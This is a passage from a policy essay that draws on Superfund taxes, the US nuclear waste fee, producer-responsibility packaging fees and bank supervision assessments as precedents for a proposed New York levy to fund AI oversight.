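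Some companies have paid twice, through the cleanup tax and through liability, and a company could pay more than the cost of the contamination it caused. An AI levy would overlap with liability in the same way if a developer paid its share of the overseer's costs and then a fine or damages for an incident. That seems fair as long as the levy pays for oversight and the fine punishes a breach. The overlap would be harder to defend if the levy also included a charge for expected harm.

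### Charging for the waste itself

Before Congress renewed Superfund in 1986, federal officials considered funding it with a national tax on hazardous waste. Congress didn't adopt the tax, but many states had their own at different rates, so factories under the same federal rules faced different charges.

The economist Hilary Sigman used these differences to study chlorinated solvents, which factories used to clean grease off metal parts. Her working paper, *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Generation and Disposal* (Sigman 1992), used reports that plants filed with EPA for 1987 to 1989, when 30 states taxed the generation or management of waste. The taxes had a small but observable effect on how much solvent waste the plants produced. They also reduced the use of landfill and similar land disposal relative to incineration and other treatment.

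The published version, *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Waste Generation and Disposal* (Sigman 1996), added another year of data and suggested that waste may respond elastically to the cost of incineration, meaning that a 10% rise in the cost would reduce waste by more than 10%. The two findings are compatible if the taxes were small compared with the other costs of disposal. If incineration costs $500 a ton and a state adds a $10 tax, the cost rises by 2%, and few people would notice if waste fell by 3% as a result.

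A later study by Shelby Gerking, summarised by the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, found no response to state tax rates in data for 1988 to 1990. A small effect is easy to miss in a few years of plant reports, so this finding conflicts less with Sigman's than it appears to. Both results suggest that the states set their rates too low to change much.

In Gerking's longer series, disposal of chlorinated solvents fell by 96% between 1988 and 2004 because factories switched to water-based cleaners and reused more solvent. With other changes this large, it is almost impossible to pick out the effect of a tax over such a period. A fixed charge per ton on this waste would also have lost 96% of its income in those 16 years, while the old sites would still have needed cleaning up. Congress instead based its fee on raw materials, which did nothing to change behaviour but protected the income. A levy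 on computing power would have much the same effect.

### A full fund and no repository

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, owners of nuclear power plants would pay the Department of Energy a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. In return, the department would begin taking their used fuel by January 31, 1998, for burial in a permanent underground repository. The fee came to about $8 million a year for a large reactor, and the owners passed it on to their customers. They also owed a one-time fee for fuel used before 1983, which some chose to defer. Companies in Illinois still owed $1.27 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025*.

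The fee raised money very well, bringing in about $750 million a year. By September 2009 the companies had paid $17.1 billion and the balance had earned $13.8 billion in interest, while the government had spent only $7.3 billion, according to Power Magazine. Most of the spending went on studies and early design work for a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only site that Congress allowed the department to consider after 1987. Nevada fought the project for decades, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010.

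Politics in Nevada was the main reason the Yucca Mountain repository failed, but the budget rules made things worse. The fees counted automatically as federal income, which made the deficit look smaller, and the Treasury in effect borrowed and spent them. Spending them on the repository required a yearly appropriation that counted against the limits on the rest of the budget, so a dollar for the repository meant a dollar less for some other programme, even though electricity customers had already paid it for that purpose.

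State electricity regulators and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, eventually sued, arguing that customers should not pay for a repository that the government had stopped building. The law required the Secretary of Energy to check regularly that the fee was the right size. He concluded that the fund could end up anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion in surplus, a range that a federal appeals court called useless. In November 2013 the court ordered him to ask Congress to set the fee to zero, as Power Magazine's *Federal Court Suspends Nuclear Waste Fee Payments* reported. Congress did not object, and the fee stopped in May 2014. By then nearly 70,000 metric tons of used fuel sat at about 100 reactors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tiny nuclear waste fee added up to billions* (2014).

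The fund has since grown from interest alone. It was worth about $51.4 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, and the government took $11.7 million out of it that year, according to the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would have to license a repository, had $209,094 of the fund's money left for the Yucca Mountain application after spending $292 in May 2025, according to its *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025).

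Taxpayers have also paid, because the government broke its promise to collect the fuel in 1998 and the companies sued for the cost of storing it. Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund* put the payments at about $500 million a year. The money comes from general revenue because a court ruled that the damages could not come out of the fund. The $51 billion may not be enough for a repository if the government ever builds one, since Earth Track cites estimates of its lifetime cost of up to $170 billion.

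The laws that reinstated Superfund's taxes let EPA spend the receipts without a yearly appropriation. Even so, Bogardus and Borst reported in 2024 that the trust fund's uncommitted balance would grow from $5.5 billion to $6 billion. Susan Bodine, who once ran EPA's waste office, told them that the agency should expect criticism for not spending what it had. Some money in the trust fund comes from settlements and can only be spent on particular sites. GAO reported that 993 accounts held $1.7 billion of this money at the end of fiscal 2013, with more than half in accounts for 33 sites.

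New York's AI levy could not build up a balance as large as the nuclear waste fund's, but it could still fail in a similar way. If legislators kept DIGIT small, developers' bills would also be small, and there would be no unspent billions to sue over.

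## Producers' fees for packaging and electronic waste

Superfund's tax on raw materials cost a careful factory as much as a careless one. For household waste, many governments have tried a policy called extended producer responsibility, which charges companies for the disposal of the products they sell. *Design for Environment Incentives from Extended Producer Responsibility* (2015), an OECD review, lists two aims for the policy, to move the cost of waste from municipalities to producers and to give producers a reason to design products that create less waste or are easier to recycle. After thirty years, there is much better evidence that the policy achieves the first aim than the second.

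### How the money follows a bottle

A producer could collect and recycle its own packaging, but hardly any do, because it is cheaper for one lorry to collect every brand. Producers instead set up a collective body, usually called a producer responsibility organisation, which charges them fees and hires collectors and recyclers. The Belgian body for household packaging is called Fost Plus. At its 2014 rates, a 1.5-litre plastic water bottle would have gone through these steps:

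1. The bottler reports how much of each material it has sold and pays €106.40 per tonne for PET, the plastic in most drinks bottles. A bottle weighs about 28 grams, so the fee is about 0.3 cents.
2. A customer drinks the water and puts the bottle out for recycling.
3. Fost Plus pays the companies that collect and sort it.
4. A recycler turns the plastic into new material. The income from selling it reduces the amount that Fost Plus has to raise in fees.

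If the same 28 grams were a mixture of materials fit only for disposal, the fee would be 1.1 cents. The bottler pays the fee even if the customer throws the bottle in the general rubbish, but in many countries the municipality then pays for disposal.

### From Sweden and Germany to the rest of Europe

In a 1990 report for the Swedish environment ministry, Thomas Lindhqvist of Lund University proposed making producers responsible for their products after use. The next year, Germany applied the idea on a large scale by requiring producers and shops to take back used packaging. Companies could instead pay Duales System Deutschland, a collective body that collected packaging from homes and let its members print a green dot on their products. The body nearly became insolvent in 1993, partly because many companies printed the dot without paying the full fee.

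Germany has let other bodies compete with its original packaging scheme since 2003. About ten now do, and fees have fallen since, according to Joltreau and Fleckinger (2020), in *Implementing a Circular Economy with Producer Responsibility Organisations*. The European Union required producer schemes for electronic waste, batteries and cars years before it required them for packaging. The packaging requirement came in 2018, with a deadline at the end of 2024, according to Eunomia's *EPR for Packaging* (2021).

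### The UK's first bills

The UK makes producers buy credits from recyclers, and in 2025 it added a much larger charge. The new scheme is meant to move the full cost of household packaging waste from taxpayers to producers. PackUK, a public body, runs the scheme and sent the first bills in October 2025.

First-year rates were £423 per tonne for plastic and £192 for glass, according to Food Manufacture's *EPR rates set to rise in 2026* (2025). The fee for a 28-gram plastic bottle would therefore be about 1.2p. Valpak's *pEPR fees confirmed* lists £266 for aluminium and £461 for fibre-based composites, such as drinks cartons. In December 2025 PackUK estimated second-year rates of £455 for plastic and £205 for glass.

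PackUK sets its fees by starting with the cost to be covered, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drug fees. It estimates what efficient collection and disposal costs councils and divides the total by the tonnes of packaging that producers report. For the year from April 2026, PackUK (2026) forecast a total of about £1.56 billion, made up of £1.47 billion for councils, £60 million to cover bills that companies fail to pay and £28 million (less than 2%) for its own administration.

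PackUK needed £1.523 billion in its first year but billed £1.46 billion, because it expected late registrations to make up the difference. Many producers then corrected their figures, and the total reported tonnage fell. Under the formula, if producers report 5% fewer tonnes, the rate would have to rise by about 5.3% to raise the same amount, so companies that reported accurately would pay for the corrections of others. PackUK's *Year 1 Extended Producer Responsibility for packaging fees update* announced in February 2026 that the government had decided not to raise the rates in the middle of the first year and would cover the gap itself, which it described as a one-off.

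PackUK has since changed its rules to discourage late corrections. After November 1, 2026, it generally won't lower a company's bill when the company revises its figures, but it will still raise the bill if the company turns out to owe more. DFS, the New York regulator that will collect the AI levy, may need a similar rule if it bases the charge on a figure that companies calculate themselves, such as revenue from frontier models.

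### American state laws and the Oregon case

Seven US states have passed packaging laws of this type. Mondaq's *A Federal Court Paused Oregon's EPR Law* lists California, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington alongside Oregon, whose law has gone furthest in the courts. Most rely on a producer body to collect the fees. The penalties can be much larger than the $1,000 a day New York charges an AI developer that fails to register. L.E.K. Consulting's *The EPR Inflection Point* (2026) gives $1,000 to $10,000 a day in Washington and $25,000 to $100,000 a day in Minnesota.

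The National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors sued Oregon in July 2025. It argued that the law unfairly charged more to companies that sell harder-to-recycle materials, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oregon Recycling Fee Law Blocked in Wholesale Distributor Case* (2026). On February 6, 2026, a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the law against the association's members.

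The state won after a five-day trial. On August 27 the court rejected claims that the law violated the members' right to due process and the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with other states. The ruling lifted the February order, as Edwards, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Federal Court Upholds Oregon's EPR Law in Full After Constitutional Challenge*. It was the first decision on a state packaging law after a full trial, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Court Upholds Oregon Packaging EPR Law*, and Oregon can keep collecting fees during any appeal.

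AI developers could bring the same kind of claim against New York, since most of the companies the state will charge are based elsewhere. The Oregon ruling should help New York's defense a little, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

### How much of the cost the fees cover

Almost everyone agrees that producers should pay for collecting and treating the waste that households sort, minus the income from selling the recovered material. Governments disagree about whether producers should also pay for packaging in general rubbish, litter, public information, and policing the scheme. In France in the mid-2010s, packaging producers paid 80% of the cost of managing their waste and municipalities paid the rest. The UK is aiming for producers to pay 100%.

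A scheme can also cover the full cost of everything it collects and still leave most of the waste to taxpayers. If a law requires producers to recycle 35% of plastic packaging, they pay for that 35%, and the other 65% goes into public bins or becomes litter. The gap is especially large for electronics. In 2010, schemes in Western Europe outside Scandinavia collected less than 10 kilograms per person, while sales were about 25 kilograms per person. Some of the difference was devices that people were still using or had left in a drawer, but some went into household rubbish or to dealers who did not report it.

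The best recent figures come from France, where producers' schemes recycled 39% of the waste they covered in 2010 and 50% in 2022, according to state inspectors (Paugam, Outters-Perehinec and colleagues, 2024, *Performances et gouvernance des filières à responsabilité élargie du producteur*). About 40% of the waste was still not collected, and two thirds of the schemes with data had missed their collection targets.

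Lack of money doesn't explain the missed targets. *Recyclage, réutilisation et réparation* (Lavarde, 2025), a report to the French Senate's finance committee, puts producers' fees at €2.3 billion in 2024, up from €1.9 billion in 2022. At the end of 2022, 18 of the bodies that collect the fees held €1 billion in reserve, half of what they had collected and about eight months of their costs. State spending on recycling and reuse rose from €176 million in 2020 to €434 million in 2024, although the producer schemes were supposed to reduce the need for it. Lavarde proposed stricter limits on the reserves and a gradual withdrawal of the state money. As with the US nuclear waste fund, though on a far smaller scale, producers paid for a service that they only partly received.

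Recupel, Belgium's body for electronics, instead ran down its reserve. It had been saving to deal with the products then on sale once people threw them away, but it later switched to paying for each year's waste out of that year's fees. Its fee for a refrigerator fell from €20 in 2002 to €10 in 2013, and its fee for a laptop fell from €2 to 5 cents. Higher prices for recovered metal and better recycling methods also helped lower the fees. Producers welcomed this, but a 5-cent fee gives a laptop maker no reason to change anything.

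### Sellers who escape

Companies that sell packaged goods without paying the fees leave other companies to cover the cost. The OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility (EPR) and the Impact of Online Sales* describes how this problem has grown with online shopping, because people can buy from foreign sellers that have no legal presence in the buyer's country and have never registered there.

Governments could make online marketplaces responsible for their sellers' fees. eBay objects in *Extended producer responsibility and online marketplaces* that a marketplace knows only what sellers declare about a product and cannot check it. eBay has an interest in saying so, but the point about checking is fair, since it never handles most of the packages. But a marketplace can refuse to list sellers who have not registered.

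Weak enforcement makes the problem worse. The French inspectors found that the authorities almost never penalised companies that avoided the fees. PackUK has sent repeated warning letters and begun to pursue debts. It also adds £60 million to the bills to cover non-payment, which is in effect a surcharge on the companies that pay.

Free riding should be a smaller problem for an AI levy, because there are only a few large frontier developers and they are well known. The most likely gap is the one that foreign online sellers use to avoid producers' fees. A developer with no office in a country can still serve users there, and collecting a fee from it would be difficult.

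### The arithmetic of a shared fee

Economists hoped that producers would design better products once they had to pay for disposal. This incentive works if each company pays for its own waste. When companies share the cost, most of the savings from one company's better design go to its competitors.

Suppose ten companies each sell a million televisions a year, and recycling a television costs €5. The collective body needs €50 million, so it charges the companies €5 per television. One company finds a design that costs €1 less to recycle but 60 cents more to make. The design is worth having because it saves 40 cents per television overall.

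| | Company pays for its own televisions | All companies pay the same fee |
|---|---|---|
| Extra manufacturing cost | €600,000 | €600,000 |
| Company's saving on fees | €1,000,000 | €100,000 |
| Result for the company | €400,000 gain | €500,000 loss |

With a shared fee, the total cost falls to €49 million and everyone's fee to €4.90. The company that changed its design saves 10 cents on each of its televisions, and its nine competitors save €900,000 between them without doing anything. In general, a company keeps a share of the saving equal to its share of the market. In this example, the company would need more than 60% of the market for the change to save it money.

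The delay between sale and disposal makes this worse. Most bodies use each year's fees to pay for that year's waste, but a television sold today may not become waste for ten years. The savings from a better design will come then, and companies will share them according to their sales at that time, so a company that has left the market will get nothing.

A modulated fee, which varies with a product's design, can solve the problem. If the body charges €4 for the new design and €5 for the others, it still collects €49 million, and the company that improved its product keeps the full €1. Any discount above 60 cents would make the change worthwhile.

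The differences in fees can be small. The OECD review cites research on a type of fastener that cuts the time needed to take apart a flat-screen television by 70%. This saves between 7 and 91 cents per television, depending on local wages. The researchers calculated that a fee difference of less than 10 cents could strengthen the incentive to use the fastener where labour costs more than €7 an hour.

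New York's AI levy has the same weakness, because a developer that makes its reports easier to review will share the savings with its competitors.

### Lighter packaging, for several reasons

Packaging fees avoid part of this problem because they depend on weight. A bottler that removes a gram of plastic from each bottle saves the fee on that gram whatever its competitors do. Between 2000 and 2010, the typical European 1.5-litre water bottle became 12% lighter and the typical soft-drink can 17% lighter, according to figures from the federation of producer bodies.

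The fees probably did little to reduce packaging. A bottler already pays for every gram of plastic it buys and for the fuel to move it, so it would make lighter bottles anyway. Fees in 25 European countries changed at different times between 1998 and 2015, so their effect can be separated from lasting differences between the countries. After allowing for other influences, such as material prices and consumption, higher fees reduced packaging by a statistically significant but tiny amount. Producers did not systematically switch from materials with high fees to materials with low ones.

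One reason is that the fees are small relative to the product's price. The campaign group Zero Waste Europe (2025) estimates that they are typically less than 2% of a product's cost and sometimes as little as 0.1%. The OECD review gives higher figures, such as 8% for the plastic pack around an electronic toy in Germany, but that is a share of the pack's cost, not the toy's. The packaging designer might notice such a fee, but the manager who decides how the toy looks on the shelf probably would not.

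These results provide little evidence about modulated fees, which hardly existed outside France at the time. Most countries charged one rate for each material, so a producer that switched from an unrecyclable plastic to one that recyclers wanted often paid the same fee.

### France's bonuses and penalties

France has tried modulated fees for longer than almost any other country. In 2015 its packaging body added 50% to the fee for a glass bottle with a ceramic cap, which contaminates recycled glass, and doubled the fee for packaging that could not be recycled. It cut the fee by 10% for cardboard with more than 50% recycled content. The electronics body charged 20% more for televisions, vacuum cleaners and laptops that contained certain flame retardants.

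The sums were often trivial, even when the percentages were large. The fee for a mobile phone without a standard charger was 2 cents instead of 1, and the penalty on a vacuum cleaner was 8 cents. No manufacturer would redesign a phone sold worldwide to save a cent on each one sold in France.

Penalties were also rare. Flore Berlingen, a former director of the campaign group Zero Waste France, told Resource Recycling that only 5% of the modulated payments were penalties and the rest were bonuses. Paper accounted for 93% of the penalties, although she thought redesign mattered more for plastics. She suggested that the fees were weak because the industry-run body that designed them wanted to avoid penalties.

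The 2015 OECD review called the French fees a success, but later assessments are much less favourable. The inspectors concluded in 2024 that modulation was too weak an incentive by itself and recommended tighter product rules at European level. Lavarde, a senator, wrote in 2025 that the modulated fees, like the other tools in a 2020 law on waste, had not met their objectives. In April 2026, Zero Waste France's *Mettre fin au système pollueurs-décideurs* argued that the schemes had no tangible effect on how companies make things. A campaign group might be expected to say so, but the inspectors and Lavarde had no such reason. The inspectors and the campaign group blame weak incentives, while Lavarde blames the lack of an overall strategy.

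The best evidence in favour of modulated fees comes from comparing countries. Europen's *EPR system performance in the European Union* (2026) sorts national schemes by how finely they vary their fees:

| Type of fee | Average packaging recycling rate |
|---|---|
| Basic rates by weight | 57.4% |
| Bonuses and penalties | 64.5% |
| Detailed rates by material, format and recyclability | 73.9% |

For rigid plastics, countries with detailed rates recycled 52.0% and those with basic rates recycled 31.3%. Europen is a packaging industry association, and the consulting arm of the waste company Veolia did the work, according to EUWID's *Circpack*. Both have an interest in the subject, though this does not make the figures wrong. The comparison cannot establish that the fees caused the difference, because a country that can run a detailed fee system probably also has good data, modern sorting plants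 and households used to separating their rubbish. Recycling rates can also rise without any producer changing a design, because they measure what happens to packaging after use. The same study found that the level of the fees did not drive waste prevention, and that the amount of waste followed national income more closely than fee design.

Britain will be the next large test. From the scheme's second year, PackUK grades packaging red, amber or green by how easy it is to recycle. The provisional fees are about 20% higher for red than for amber, and about 9% lower for green, according to RECOUP's *Defra Announce EPR Illustrative Base Fees for 2026-2027*. The fee on a 30-gram plastic tray would be about 1.6p if red and 1.2p if green. Shoppers will not notice the difference, but a company that sells 100 million trays a year would save almost £400,000 a year by switching from red to green, which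 is enough to pay for some design work.

PackUK sets its rates to match a total cost, so modulation does not have to reduce its income, unlike the charge per incident in the first section's example. But the discount for green packaging depends on other companies paying more. As more packaging is rated green, red packaging brings in less extra money to fund the discount, so the discount shrinks.

American states use different factors to adjust producers' fees. *Eco-modulation requirements set EPR programs apart* (Heffernan, 2024) compared four states' rules and found that recycled content was the only factor they all used. A company that sells the same box nationwide will have different incentives to change it in different states.

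A few fees are large enough for manufacturers to notice. In 2013, Belgium charged €2.70 for an optical smoke detector and €30 for one containing a small radioactive source. Regulators have also used bans. A European law restricting six hazardous substances in electronics led companies to change their products worldwide, which no national fee has done.

### Japan's appliance makers

Japan came closest to making companies pay for their own products. Since 2001, makers of televisions, refrigerators, washing machines and air conditioners have had to take back and recycle their own brands. Companies such as Sharp, Sony and Mitsubishi Electric run both factories and recycling plants. They have sent their designers to train at the recycling plants, where seeing workers struggle with hidden screws may lead them to choose different ones.

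Even so, the law probably did not cause much redesign. Manufacturers of consumer electronics told researchers that such laws were an important influence on their designs, but the economist Margaret Walls reviewed the examples and found that most of the changes were well under way before the laws took effect. The Japanese system is also less individual than it looks. The manufacturers formed two groups, each with its own recycling network, and collectors sort old appliances by brand just to send them to the right group. Companies within a group largely share the costs, so the television example still applies, but with fewer companies.

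Japanese green tea producers changed their packaging without a modulated fee. They used to sell the tea in green plastic bottles, which spoiled the colour of recycled clear plastic and had to be collected separately. The producers agreed to switch to clear bottles with green labels. One company switching alone would have gained little, but together they all gained from lower collection costs. Researchers who reviewed several case studies similarly concluded that producer responsibility in general contributes to better design but seldom sets off the change.

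### Bodies run by the companies that pay

Most producer bodies are non-profit organisations owned by the companies that pay the fees. These companies have good reasons to keep costs down, and they know their products. Joltreau and Fleckinger built an economic model of what different kinds of body would charge. In the model, an independent body with no competitors always has a reason to charge something other than the true cost of recycling, either to make a profit or, if it is a non-profit, to grow. A body fully controlled by its producers charges exactly that cost. But the cost leaves out the environmental damage from waste, so producers still use more material than is best for society.

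The model assumes that the government sets a recycling target and that the body meets it. The French inspectors found that the bodies often missed their targets. They concluded that control by producers lets the bodies put low fees ahead of reaching their targets. The conflict is greatest over repair and reuse, because a company that sells new washing machines gains nothing when people repair old ones. The inspectors recommended that producers keep paying into the repair and reuse funds but that a public agency run them.

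Ecomaison's *Rapport de la mission sur la gouvernance et l'efficience des filières REP* (2024), a joint response from the French producer bodies, called the inspectors' verdict on governance severe but fair and expressed reservations about some of the proposals.

Modulated fees create a conflict among producers. Those whose products are hard to recycle lose from higher penalties, and they sit on the same boards as the others, so agreement is difficult. Letting competitors agree on fees in private also gives them an opportunity to fix prices. The OECD review therefore recommended that governments promote and monitor modulated fees.

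Disputes have become common in France. Envie, a network of non-profit repair businesses, took the electronics body Ecosystem to court after losing a contract. In the summer of 2025 Le Relais, which collects used clothes, accused the textile body Refashion of failing to pass on producers' fees. The government has paused the scheme for building materials because of its difficulties.

The state is badly equipped to deal with these problems. Five administrations oversee the schemes with about 57 full-time-equivalent staff between them, and the one that can impose penalties cannot use the main database. The strongest sanction is to withdraw a body's licence, but where a sector has only one body, that would shut down recycling for the whole sector. The inspectors proposed a single independent regulator that could settle disputes and impose quicker, more proportionate penalties.

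France already charges the producer bodies a levy to help pay for their own supervision, an arrangement that closely resembles New York's AI levy. The country's highest administrative court upheld it in March 2024. Lavarde wants to raise the levy until it covers the full cost of supervision, so that taxpayers do not pay for the extra inspectors. The industry can run the service, but it pays the state to check the results. An industry-funded AI standards body of the kind Demis Hassabis proposed would also need a public supervisor, with its own budget, to keep those two jobs separate.

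### A public administrator in Britain

In the UK, a government body called PackUK runs the packaging fee scheme. It sits within the environment department, and ministers from England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland share control of it. Producers do not set their own fees, although PackUK takes advice from a steering group and several technical committees.

Public control still leaves some conflicts of interest. Councils receive the money and their costs determine the size of the bill, so they have little reason to report low costs. PackUK tries to limit this by paying what a model estimates an efficient service should cost, and it can reduce payments to a council that spends the money on something else. Producers can reasonably complain that they pay for a service they do not control. French producers have long made the same argument against paying municipalities' full costs.

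The UK still gives the industry some role. In May 2026, PackUK was finalising the appointment of a producer responsibility organisation to carry out several functions on its behalf. PackUK has not said that producers will set the fees, which caused the most trouble in the French system.

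## Bank and nuclear regulators funded by the firms they supervise

Fees pay for most of the supervision of American banks and nuclear power plants, but only the banks can change regulators. A bank can change its charter, the licence that allows it to operate, and with it the agency that examines it and collects its fees. A nuclear plant's owner has no such choice, because only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial power reactors. British producers that pay PackUK's packaging fee also have no other scheme to join. Comparing banks with nuclear plants helps to separate the effect of charging fees from the effect of letting firms change regulators.

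### A choice of supervisor

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department, charters national banks. It charges each one an assessment every six months, based mainly on the bank's assets, at a rate that falls as the bank grows. State agencies charter the other banks and are funded mostly by similar assessments. A state bank also has a federal examiner, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Neither generally charges for examinations. The Federal Reserve covers its costs from income on the securities it owns, and the FDIC covers its costs from the insurance premiums that both national and state banks pay.

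A national bank pays for all its supervision, while a state bank pays only for the state's share, so converting from a national to a state charter usually saves money. *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments*, the OCC's notice for 2026, also provides for refunds to banks that leave the federal system.

The OCC also charges a bank more if its safety rating is poor, up to double the normal assessment on part of its assets. The surcharge covers some of the extra work that a weak bank creates, but it gives the bank one more reason to look for another supervisor.

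Supervisors sometimes respond to this competition by cutting their fees. For 2023 the OCC lowered its rates by 40% on a bank's first $200 million of assets and by 20% on assets between $200 million and $20 billion. Chase's *OCC to Cut Bank Assessment Fees by 40% in 2023* reports that the acting comptroller, Michael Hsu, expected the change to save community banks up to $41.3 million and help them compete on more equal terms.

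Competition between regulators through lower fees does little harm if the quality of supervision stays the same, but competition through softer rules is more worrying. In 2004 JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved their main American banks from New York charters to national ones, months after the OCC had declared that many state lending laws did not apply to national banks. New York's banking department, which later became part of DFS, lost the assessments they had paid. In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) found signs that supervisors rated banks that had switched to their charter more favourably than similar banks.

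Fee income also weakens elected politicians' control over regulators, because an agency that needs no appropriation has less reason to please an appropriations committee. Zaring (2023), a legal scholar, describes American bank regulators as secretive and effectively unsupervised by Congress, the President or the courts. Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast (2007), in *Who pays for banking supervision?*, sorted countries by whether taxpayers, banks or both paid, and found that public funding was more common where the central bank supervised banks.

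### Washington Mutual and its regulator

Thrifts, or savings associations, are lenders that specialise in home loans. Congress set up the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after hundreds of thrifts had failed, and funded it through assessments on thrifts. Its largest payer by far was Washington Mutual, known as WaMu. Senator Carl Levin, who led an investigation into the bank's collapse, said in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that it had $300 billion in assets and 43,000 employees.

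Washington Mutual (WaMu) paid the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. OTS still supervised about 765 thrifts in 2009. If WaMu had switched to a national bank charter, OTS would have had to shrink by about an eighth or raise the other thrifts' fees by 14% to 18%.

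The threat that a lender would change charter was realistic, because large lenders did so. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, turned its national bank into a savings bank, which moved its assessments from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The switch does not prove that Countrywide wanted gentler supervision. OTS could supervise both a savings bank and its parent company, so the switch also left Countrywide with one federal regulator instead of two. But OTS could see from it that a charter change could bring in a large source of fees, and could presumably take one away.

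The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) repeatedly identified serious weaknesses in Washington Mutual's (WaMu's) lending, risk management and appraisals from 2004 to 2008, with more than 500 serious deficiencies in total. Each time, WaMu promised to fix them and did not, but OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. OTS also obstructed the FDIC's attempts to examine WaMu. In a 2008 email, OTS director John Reich called WaMu's chief executive his largest constituent. WaMu failed that September, in the largest bank failure in American history.

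The Senate investigators criticised regulators who treated banks as constituents, and The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* presents their findings as a case of regulatory capture. The share of the agency's budget that came from WaMu makes that plausible, but fees are only one possible explanation. Many officials in the 2000s thought that markets would discipline lenders better than examiners could. WaMu was also profitable until 2007, and it is hard for any supervisor to stop a bank from doing what makes it profitable. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* reports one examiner's account that colleagues mocked his gloomy forecasts by calling him "the housing 'bubble' boy". Their mockery seems to reflect shared optimism more than fear of losing WaMu's fees.

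The FDIC pressed for a harsher view of Washington Mutual in 2008. It had no examination fee to lose, but the bank's collapse could have emptied the FDIC's insurance fund. Its toughness may therefore have come as much from having money at risk as from not depending on the bank's fees.

Supervisors usually know when a bank is in trouble. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that American supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy, and that stricter supervision makes troubled banks recognise more of their losses. The WaMu case fits this pattern, since examiners identified the problems and supervision failed later, when managers had to decide whether to act on the findings.

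Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency took over the federal thrifts the following year, and the FDIC took over those with state charters. The act also made it much harder for a bank under a serious enforcement order to switch regulators by changing its charter.

The transfer of OTS thrifts to the OCC is better evidence about fees than the scandal itself. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) found that supervision became stricter after the transfer and that the thrifts increased their lending to small businesses by about 10%, which suggests that stricter supervision improved how they were run. The OCC also charges assessments, so most of these thrifts still paid their own supervisor. But they no longer had a separate regulator that depended on them, and a firm of WaMu's size would have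 provided a smaller share of the OCC's income than of the OTS's. The OCC also had a different culture and took over just after a financial crisis, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

### Examiners who take turns at the same bank

Comparing a strict supervisor's banks with a lenient one's is usually misleading, because weak banks may choose the lenient supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that two supervisors gave the same bank under the same rules. This was possible because state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, at intervals of 12 or 18 months, and which one comes next is set by the schedule regardless of the bank's condition.

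Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. In an early version of the study, federal examiners made 76% of the downgrades at state banks examined by both the Federal Reserve and a state agency, and 65% at banks examined by both the FDIC and a state agency. State examiners also reversed some of the federal downgrades when they next examined the banks. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns. States with more lenient supervision had more bank failures.

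These results are hard to explain by differences between banks and even harder to explain by fees. State agencies do rely on assessments from banks that can switch regulators, while the federal examiners charge nothing for examinations. But state agencies also have smaller budgets and answer to governors who worry about local jobs. The 2012 working paper by Agarwal and colleagues attributed part of the leniency to capture by the industry. The published version instead linked the gap to the weight that state supervisors give to the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources. It found no support for self-interest as an explanation, including the hope of a job at a bank.

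State officials disputed the work. Their association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on the working paper, and critics pointed out that two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve banks. That affiliation is relevant, but the rotation leaves little room for a preference for federal supervisors to affect the result. A stronger objection would be that federal examiners were too harsh, but the higher failure rates in lenient states suggest that they were not.

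Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, tried to isolate the effect of fees on bank supervision. They used fee schedules in which the rate changes at set asset sizes. Suppose a bank pays $200 for each extra $1 million of assets until it reaches $1 billion, and $150 for each extra $1 million after that. Banks just above and just below $1 billion are much alike, but the supervisor collects less in extra fees when the larger one grows. If the way examiners' treatment varies with bank size also changes at that point, the fee is a likely reason. Kisin and Manela found that banks paying higher fees got more lenient supervision.

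This result is more relevant to the question than the rotation study, but it is weaker evidence. Many other banking rules also start at round numbers of assets, and any of them could affect examiners at the same point as the fee. The result also comes from banks near the thresholds, so it does not show how OTS would have treated a bank of WaMu's size. The paper has not appeared in a journal, and Manela lists it under "Not so working papers" in *Working papers*, his list of publications.

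Supervisors can favour big banks even when banks cannot switch charters. *Supranational supervision*, a study of European banks, found that local supervisors favoured larger banks and that the central supervisor removed this bias. For loans to the same company, the central supervisor required banks to hold more capital than local supervisors did. But its distance from the banks also meant that it lost some of the information in their own risk models.

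Together, the studies are strong evidence that it matters who the supervisor is, and modest evidence that fees are part of the reason. I think the local ties of state supervisors are the biggest part.

### How reactor owners pay the NRC

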